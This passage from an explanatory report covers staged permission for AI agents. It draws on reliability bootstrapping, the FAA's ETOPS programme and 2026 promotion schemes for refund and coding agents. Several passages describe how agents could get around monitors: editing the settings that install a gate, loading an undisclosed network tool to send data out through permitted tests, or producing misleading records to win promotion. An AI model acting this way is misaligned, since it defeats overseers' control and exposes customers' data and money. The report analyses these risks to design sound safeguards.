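A short calculation shows the most that an old record can contribute. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 70% chance that the old failure rate carries over to the new stage. If it does, a perfect old record settles the matter, and the shop can be certain that the agent meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the old record is irrelevant, and the shop has only the confidence it would have had without it, say 30%. Its overall confidence is then at most

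0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

Another million clean cases at the old limit would leave the 79% unchanged, because they would look the same whether or not the rate carries over. In general, if t is the chance of carry-over and c is the confidence without it, the cap is t + (1 − t)c. The theorem on endless old records gives the cap for c = 0, which is t, because in the worst case a system that is not "no worse" fails the requirement.

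The shop would have to be 93% sure of carry-over to reach 95% while c stays at 30%. It may be easier to raise c with evidence about the new stage that doesn't depend on the old log. If a realistic sandbox raised c to 80%, the cap would be 94%. Strigini (2025) describes a similar use of backup arguments in safety assessment. A developer may claim to have shown that the probability of an accident is at most one in ten million, but regulators still like to see independent support for a weaker claim, such as one in ten thousand. The backup limits the initial risk in case the main claim is wrong, and it matters less as safe operation accumulates.

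### More of the same work

Sometimes the shop only wants the agent to handle more cases, with the same tools, limits and supervision. The failure rate then carries over by assumption, but more cases still mean more chances to fail. If the shop starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean tasks the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

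After 100 clean tasks, this gives a 91% chance of no failure in the next 10 tasks and a 50% chance of none in the next 100. If the shop wants to be 95% sure of no failure, it can allow only five more tasks before it reassesses.

This prior is very pessimistic about an agent that has passed serious tests, since it starts with even odds that the agent fails more than half the time. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from a more favourable belief, in which the assessor has some confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never cause a mishap. If the system does have faults, the paper assumes whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. The result depends on the ratio of future to past operation, and the table gives the starting confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap.

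| Further operation, relative to the clean past | Starting confidence that the system never fails |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| As much again | 82% |
| Twice as much | 88% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| Ten times as much | 93% |

In *confidence bootstrapping*, the owner allows a limited amount of operation, uses the clean result to justify a larger amount, and repeats the process. If the owner starts out 82% confident that the system has no faults, and it has completed 100 tasks without a mishap, it may do another 100, then 200, then 400. Each stage carries a risk of up to 5%, but the chance of a mishap over the system's whole life is at most 18%, the initial probability that it has any faults.

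When the number of systems also grows, the allowance runs out sooner in calendar time. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five specialised vehicles, such as those in a mine, that operate for 24 months without a mishap. With a starting confidence of 92%, these 120 vehicle-months support another 600 vehicle-months. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the allowance never falls below about 15 months. A shop that runs many copies of its agent should therefore set the length of a stage in cases rather than weeks.

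*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to new airliners. Test flights may support confidence in a small fleet's first six months of operation, though not in the aircraft type's whole service life. Operating experience from those months can then support confidence in the next six.

### What bootstrapping leaves out

It is hard to justify believing that a language-model agent never fails. Bishop and colleagues consider this belief plausible for simple, thoroughly checked safety systems, but not for the complex software that drives a car on public roads. They also discuss the weaker belief that the failure rate is probably below some very small number. This works for short periods, but the worst-case predicted failure rate then never drops below that number, however long the system runs without a mishap.

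In the basic method, one mishap removes all confidence, because it proves that the system can fail. This may be reasonable for a vehicle expected to go millions of miles without a serious accident. A refund agent with an acceptable failure rate will probably still make an occasional harmful mistake, so the shop needs a method that allows for some failures.

Such a method may need a more detailed log. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. If the log records one failure without its type, the worst-case confidence can recover after enough further clean cases. If the log gives the type, and the assessor has no basis for saying how rare each type can be, that confidence never recovers. The vaguer log therefore supports a more optimistic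 conclusion, even under a method designed to be conservative. A shop should at least record whether its agent paid a false claim or refused a genuine one.

Bootstrapping also assumes that the system doesn't change and that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and point out that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a large fleet will operate. Their calculations also treat mishaps as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the conservative calculation, but the system and the mix of cases must still stay the same.

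For the refund agent, this means the calculation can't justify raising the limit, adding a tool, removing the clerk or switching to a new version of the model. It also can't justify longer unsupervised runs, in which the agent can build on its own mistakes. It can only justify sending more complaints of the same kind to the same agent under the same supervision. Even that may eventually change the conditions, if a larger operation attracts more fraud.

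Bishop and colleagues suggest extending the method to changes that can be shown not to reduce safety. For most widenings, this extension would rely on the same "no worse" belief that the shop couldn't defend.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on testing autonomous systems, rejects the approach more broadly. It argues that using an initial period without mishaps to justify further testing exposes road users to undue risk, and that phased deployment has the same problem. The disagreement is partly about where the starting confidence comes from. Bishop and colleagues require some confidence before operation begins, and state that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". If a shop's only reason to trust its agent is 100 clean tasks, its next hundred customers bear most of the risk of finding out whether the agent is safe. The talk proposes bootstrapping instead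 on the safety case, the whole structured argument that the system is safe. The shop would then base each new stage on its reasons for expecting the agent to be safe there, of which the clean log is only one.

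## Staged promotion in practice: aircraft rules and schemes for AI agents

Aviation regulators treat a good operating record as one of several reasons to widen a permission. Since 1953, US rules have by default required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed the plane can hold on one engine. If an engine fails over an ocean, the other has to carry the plane to land. As engines became more reliable, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines fly these planes farther from airports in stages, under a programme called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes this history.

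The FAA allowed diversions of up to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) allowed diversions longer than 180 minutes on some routes. To qualify, each combination of plane and engine has to keep its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns below a limit, which gets stricter as the permitted diversion gets longer.

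| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Rough chance of losing both engines on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

The last column is a simplified calculation, not the FAA's risk model. It assumes an eight-hour flight, independent failures, and a diversion of the full permitted length after any shutdown. At the 180-minute limit, the chance that either engine shuts down during the flight is 0.032%, and the chance that the remaining engine fails in the next three hours is 0.006%. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 52 million. The calculated risk falls as permitted diversions get longer because the shutdown limits also get stricter.

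The combination normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. The maximum shutdown rate for 180-minute approval allows five shutdowns in that time. A type with a rate above 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours could still be approved for 120 minutes if its maker listed fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline also needed 12 months' experience with the combination before flying 120-minute routes, and 12 more months on those routes before flying 180-minute ones.

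Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives the programme much of the credit because it made manufacturers and airlines fix the causes of shutdowns. Engines might have improved anyway, but the wider permission didn't make them less reliable.

### Why the engine record carried over

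An engine does much the same work 40 minutes from an airport as it does 150 minutes away, so the FAA counts shutdowns across the whole world fleet, including planes that never fly ETOPS routes. A shutdown on a short route is usually manageable because the plane can soon reach an airport on its other engine. Regulators could therefore count real failures where they posed little danger, then calculate how dangerous the same failures would be farther from an airport.

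The engine record couldn't cover everything that gets worse on a long diversion, such as a fire in the cargo hold. The FAA says its safety finding "was never limited to engine reliability alone". It puts the rate of cargo fires at about one per 10 million flight hours, and an airline would need some 30 million hours without a fire to establish that rate from its record alone. Instead of waiting for such a record, the FAA requires fire suppression that lasts for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. It also requires enough fuel to reach an airport if the cabin loses pressure and the plane has to fly low.

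Later approvals relied even less on service history. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way for manufacturers to gain approval by showing, through analysis and testing, that a new plane doesn't repeat the design flaws of earlier ones. Airlines could also qualify without first building up experience with the particular plane and engine, and by 2008 most new approvals had come that way.

In 2018 the FAA found a hazard that a shutdown rate from ordinary flights could easily miss. Certain Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787 had compressor blades that vibrated at high thrust under some conditions, which could crack them, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018). When one engine fails, pilots normally run the other at its maximum continuous thrust, so a long diversion would keep the surviving engine in the condition most likely to break it.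 The FAA cut the permitted diversion time for these planes from 330 to 140 minutes, as AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports.

The rough calculation above assumes that the surviving engine is no more likely to fail than usual. If it were 100 times as likely to fail per hour, the chance of losing both engines on a 330-minute route would rise from 1 in 114 million to about 1 in 1.1 million, with no change in the ordinary shutdown rate. This factor of 100 is the multiplier k from the earlier bounds. Regulators learned of the problem through inspections and engineering analysis as well as from failures in service.

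### Which agent permissions resemble an engine

Removing the clerk's approval from small refunds comes closest. The agent drafts refunds either way, and a wrong draft does no harm if the clerk catches it. With a log of rejected drafts and some planted errors, the shop can estimate the agent's error rate before letting it act alone. The shop has to assume that the agent will draft with the same care when its drafts take effect immediately, and Yu and colleagues' payment experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

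Raising an agent's refund limit is only partly like letting an aircraft fly farther from land. The shop can measure how often the agent misreads a receipt, but it can't use the old record to predict how many forged receipts the new limit will attract. Engine records don't have this problem, because people don't respond to a longer permitted distance by causing engine failures.

A longer unsupervised run can raise an agent's failure rate, because one error can make further errors more likely and a long run can push the agent's instructions out of its context. This is closer to the 787's problem, where the longer operation itself raises the failure rate, than to a longer diversion, where the failure rate stays the same but applies for more time.

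An agent without permission to delete customer records can't make a wrong deletion, so its log contains no equivalent of the harmless shutdown to count. Similarly, if two permissions are dangerous only together, the log of an agent that has never held both can't show the failures they cause in combination. In these cases the shop, like the FAA with cargo fires, needs safeguards that work even if the agent fails, such as a way to restore deleted records.

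Even where the comparison holds, aviation has advantages that a shop would have to create for itself. The FAA defines exactly what counts as an in-flight engine shutdown. Briefly cycling the engine's start control counts, even if the engine then runs normally, but it doesn't count if the engine's own controls relight it automatically. Companies that use agents have no shared definition of a failure. They also change models, instructions and tools far more often than airlines change engines, and two customers' copies of an agent may do quite different work, so their records are harder to pool.

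### Promotion rules for agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply staged permission to AI agents. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) rank an agent separately for each skill. The agent first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect if a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, promotion depends mainly on the share of outputs that people correct, which must be below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If the system has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must authorise every promotion.

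As written, the rule would hold back a faultless agent, because if people corrected nothing in either period, the share of corrected outputs hasn't fallen. At the final level, people step in only for exceptions, so the share can fall because they look at fewer outputs. The system automatically demotes a skill when corrections rise too far, so this trigger becomes less sensitive just as the agent starts acting alone. A second trigger demotes a skill when inputs are too unlike the familiar ones, which doesn't depend on people noticing errors. Weber and Taneja also recommend occasionally planting errors to check that reviewers are paying attention.

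The ledger in Taneja and Weber's later paper keeps a separate count of consecutive approvals for each pairing of a resource and a class of action, such as writing documentation in one code repository. A good record on one pairing therefore can't unlock any other, including the same action in another repository.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a scheme that relies less on track records and requires evidence to be both valid and applicable to current conditions. A trading agent's test results may be valid, but if the tests assumed a calm market, they stop supporting autonomous trading when the market is in turmoil. The system would then lower the agent's position limits, require human approval, or let it only make recommendations, even though the agent has not changed. If the evidence applies again later, or new evidence replaces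 it, the agent can regain its authority up to a declared ceiling.

The scheme also deals with actions already waiting in a queue. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. If the system approved an order under version 41 and a later cut in authority created version 42, the checkpoint rejects the order just before it would reach the broker, and the agent has to request approval again.

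The weak point is the list of conditions on which the evidence depends. The system can respond to market turmoil only if someone has recorded that the tests assumed a calm market. Before 2018, an equivalent list for the 787 would have needed to state that the shutdown record assumed ordinary thrust. A shop would likewise struggle to list everything about its customers, its clerk and its software that its agent's good record depended on.

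*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a scheme that checks each consequential action instead of promoting agents on their track record. Every such action must pass mandatory checks, such as whether the information is fresh and whether a qualified reviewer is available in time. If any check fails or returns no result, the action is blocked, however good the agent's other scores are. A reviewer's approval also lapses if the input, the output or the software component changes before the agent acts.

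| Scheme | What the evidence is tied to | What widens authority | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOPS | Plane and engine type, and airline | Low shutdown rate, design review and regulator's approval | Unsafe condition, or a common cause behind shutdowns |
| Weber and Taneja | Skill | Few and falling corrections, plus a person's authorisation | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar inputs |
| Taneja and Weber | Resource and class of action | Unbroken run of approvals | A rejection resets the count |
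| Shajari | Current operating conditions | New or restored evidence, below a ceiling | Evidence that no longer applies |
| Zabolotnii | Individual action | No promotion | Any failed or unanswered check |

The ETOPS rules react more slowly to failures than the automatic schemes. Ten twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one engine shutdown puts their airline at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01 for the longest routes. The FAA says it won't withdraw an airline's approval on the rate alone. The airline has to investigate each shutdown, and the FAA acts if the fixes aren't working or the shutdowns share a cause. This makes sense when withdrawal would suspend routes and strand aircraft. A shop loses much less by demoting its clerk for a week, so it can do that first and investigate afterwards.

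### What has been tested

None of these agent schemes has evidence comparable to the ETOPS record. The pilot of the Digital Apprentice measured the quality of written answers, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. Generating answers in a different way raised that score to 0.905. This supports monitoring several qualities separately, since a large drop in one can have little effect on the average. The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rule selects agents that do well after promotion.

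Taneja and Weber tested their gate with a live agent that followed installation instructions from 53 published skill documents. In 23 cases the agent tried an action that the gate never lets an agent perform unattended, and the gate stopped it every time. This is useful evidence that the gate can block such actions, but again no agent earned promotion and then worked without review.

Shajari tested a software implementation of assurance-conditioned authorization in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. Authority shrank and recovered as designed, and the gateway rejected outdated orders. The tests covered only this one field, and they can't show whether the rules would prevent losses in a real market.

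Zabolotnii's tests are also synthetic. On 174 cases, a rule that added up risk scores let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, while the mandatory checks did much better. When Zabolotnii adjusted the scoring rule with hindsight, it matched the checks on every case. Another company's model then wrote 124 new cases without access to the checks, and the scoring rule and the checks both let through 35 of the 79 bad actions. Neither could respond to a problem that no check was designed to detect. Promotion schemes have the same limit, because a record of corrections contains only the errors that someone or something could detect.

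### The price of an unbroken run

The zero-failure formula gives the number of clean cases an owner needs, but it doesn't give the number of cases a person will have to review before such a run occurs. If every rejection restarts the count and the agent's actions fail independently at rate ε, the expected number of reviews before a run of N clean ones is

(1 − p^N) / (ε · p^N), where p = 1 − ε.

Taneja and Weber calculate this for an agent whose failure rate is the highest the owner will tolerate. The last column below uses the same formula for an agent that fails a tenth as often.

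| Example of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean run needed | Expected approvals at that rate | Expected approvals at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and tests | 10% | 29 | 202 | 34 |
| Ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 | 69 |
| Business code and merges | 2% | 149 | 965 | 174 |
| A stricter standard | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | 697 |

A good agent therefore needs many fewer approvals for promotion than the headline figures, while an agent that fails more often than the owner will tolerate needs far more. If the owner tolerates a 2% failure rate and the agent's true rate is 5%, promotion takes about 42,000 approvals on average. Any agent that shouldn't pass will still do so eventually, by luck, if the owner is patient enough.

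At 30 seconds per approval, 965 approvals take about eight hours. That may be reasonable for one frequent kind of action in one repository. But the ledger counts approvals separately for each repository, so an owner with ten repositories would have to spend about 80 hours on that kind of action alone. In the live trial, the agent triggered about 2.7 requests to run ordinary shell commands per skill document, so reaching 392 requests would take roughly 143 installations. Taneja and Weber concede that for rarer actions, the calculation is better read as a reason not to automate them.

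An owner could reduce the new evidence needed by pooling evidence across repositories or by keeping the earlier history after a rejection. ETOPS does both, since it uses a 12-month average across the world fleet. Taneja and Weber prefer strict separation, because a pooled record can hide a repository where the agent does badly. This concern applies more to agents than to engines, which do nearly the same job on every plane.

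For 13 of the 33 classes of action, no number of approvals is enough for promotion. These include reading credentials, running code fetched from the internet, deploying software, and deleting a repository. Taneja and Weber exclude them because a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. The refund shop might likewise always require a person's approval for changes to a customer's payment details.

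Taneja and Weber work for Pheo Inc, which sells a system of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that owners need more careful promotion rules. However, the arithmetic is easy to check, and it is unfavorable to their product, which still promotes agents after ten clean approvals by default. They propose the separate thresholds in the table but haven't yet built them.

### A ceiling on earned authority

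The list of actions that never qualify is a simple form of ceiling. Zhang and Zhang generalized the idea in July 2026. In their scheme, a user who grants authority also fixes the largest set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. The agent's active authority can shrink at any time and grow again when stated evidence conditions are met, but the system removes anything above the ceiling, which only a new grant from the user can raise.

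Suppose the refund shop sets a ceiling of $500 per refund with no account edits, and starts the agent at $50. A good record could raise the active limit to $100 or $500, but never to $501. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay below the ceiling through a chain of four sets:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling.

Each set lies inside the next, so the actual effects must lie inside the ceiling. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence, so a misleading or forged record can let the agent reach $500 too early but can't let it go beyond that.

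The chain holds only under several assumptions. Every protected action must pass through a monitor, with no other route to the payment system. An action must have only the effects the monitor has verified in the request. An agent that hands work to another agent can't pass on more authority than it has. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. Taneja and Weber's gate doesn't fully meet this last condition, because an agent that can run commands on the same machine can edit the settings that install the gate.

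The monitor also needs adequate information about what the agent can currently do. Zhang and Zhang show what happens without it, using an agent that is allowed to edit code and run local tests. The agent's software loads a new network tool without informing the monitor. The agent then runs a permitted test whose output goes to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request for a local test and allows it, so the agent can send data out any number of times while passing every check.

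Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee caps losses only at what the highest limit allows, because an agent that can produce all the evidence it needs for promotion can, in the worst case, reach that limit. A shop that automatically raises the limit to $500 after enough clean refunds should therefore treat $500 as the amount at risk from the first day. Intermediate limits still reduce the expected losses from an honest agent that makes mistakes, but they don't protect the shop from a dishonest one unless some step depends on something outside the agent's control, such as an independent audit.

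### The same agent in a riskier phase

An agent can also move into unfamiliar conditions without being given new permissions. In Zhang and Zhang's main example, a programming agent edits code and runs tests, then has to publish the result to a shared repository. The model, tools and permissions stay the same, but the agent's mistakes now affect everyone who uses the repository instead of only a private copy.

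If the owner gave the agent permission for both phases at the start, the access log doesn't show when the risk rises. A record of 598 clean editing steps, however recent, doesn't cover publishing. A system that asks for fresh approval only when the agent's tools change would also miss the transition. The refund agent would change similarly if it spent three weeks checking claims from a product recall and then paid all of them in one afternoon.

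Zhang and Zhang propose attaching authority to the phase. Along with the ceiling, the grant lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. If the agent enters a phase that isn't on the list, the system suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. Even in a listed phase, the grant can require a separate check before the agent uses its more dangerous permissions.

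This works best when the phases have clear boundaries. Software can recognise a command that publishes code, but it has more trouble recognising when a customer-service conversation turns from giving information to negotiating a settlement. Zhang and Zhang assume a reliable judge for such questions without saying how to build one. Their paper contains no measurements, so it is unknown how often a real system would miss a transition or interrupt harmless work.

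### Harm below the ceiling

An agent can do a lot of damage without exceeding its ceiling. If the shop permits refunds of up to $500 and the agent wrongly issues 1,000 refunds of that size, the shop loses $500,000. Zhang and Zhang's full model lets a grant include a budget of actions. A budget of 20 refunds would limit the shop's loss to $10,000, though the agent could still send all 20 to the wrong people.

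Permissions can also combine to cause a harm that the ceiling doesn't describe. If an agent may both read private files and send messages, it can leak a customer's data even though each effect stays below the ceiling. Preventing this requires tracking where information goes, which the proof leaves out.

The hardest practical problem is choosing the ceiling and deciding when to raise it. A ceiling that is too high offers little protection, and one that is too low keeps interrupting useful work. Zhang and Zhang leave the choice to the product's default settings, the organisation's policy or the rules for the task. The vendor that sets the defaults may benefit when customers let agents do more, and the people who write the organisation's policy may be under pressure to save reviewers' time.

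Raising the ceiling also brings back the original inference problem. The ceiling doesn't rise automatically with a good record, but the person who issues a new grant will probably be reassured by that record. If the shop's manager raises the ceiling from $500 to $5,000 because the agent did well at $500, the manager is relying on the same evidence that the rule doesn't allow to raise the ceiling automatically. Requiring the manager's approval helps only if the manager also considers what the record leaves out.

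A ceiling doesn't have to be permanent. The FAA raised its limits several times, partly because the engine record was so good. But airlines couldn't raise the limits themselves, and the FAA examined fuel, fires, communications and diversion airports as well as engines. It also tied most permissions beyond 180 minutes to particular regions, and told airlines to stay within 180 minutes wherever they could. In the North Pacific, it allowed 207 minutes only for flights when the usual airports within 180 minutes were unavailable. A shop could likewise raise the agent's ceiling for one product recall and lower it afterward.
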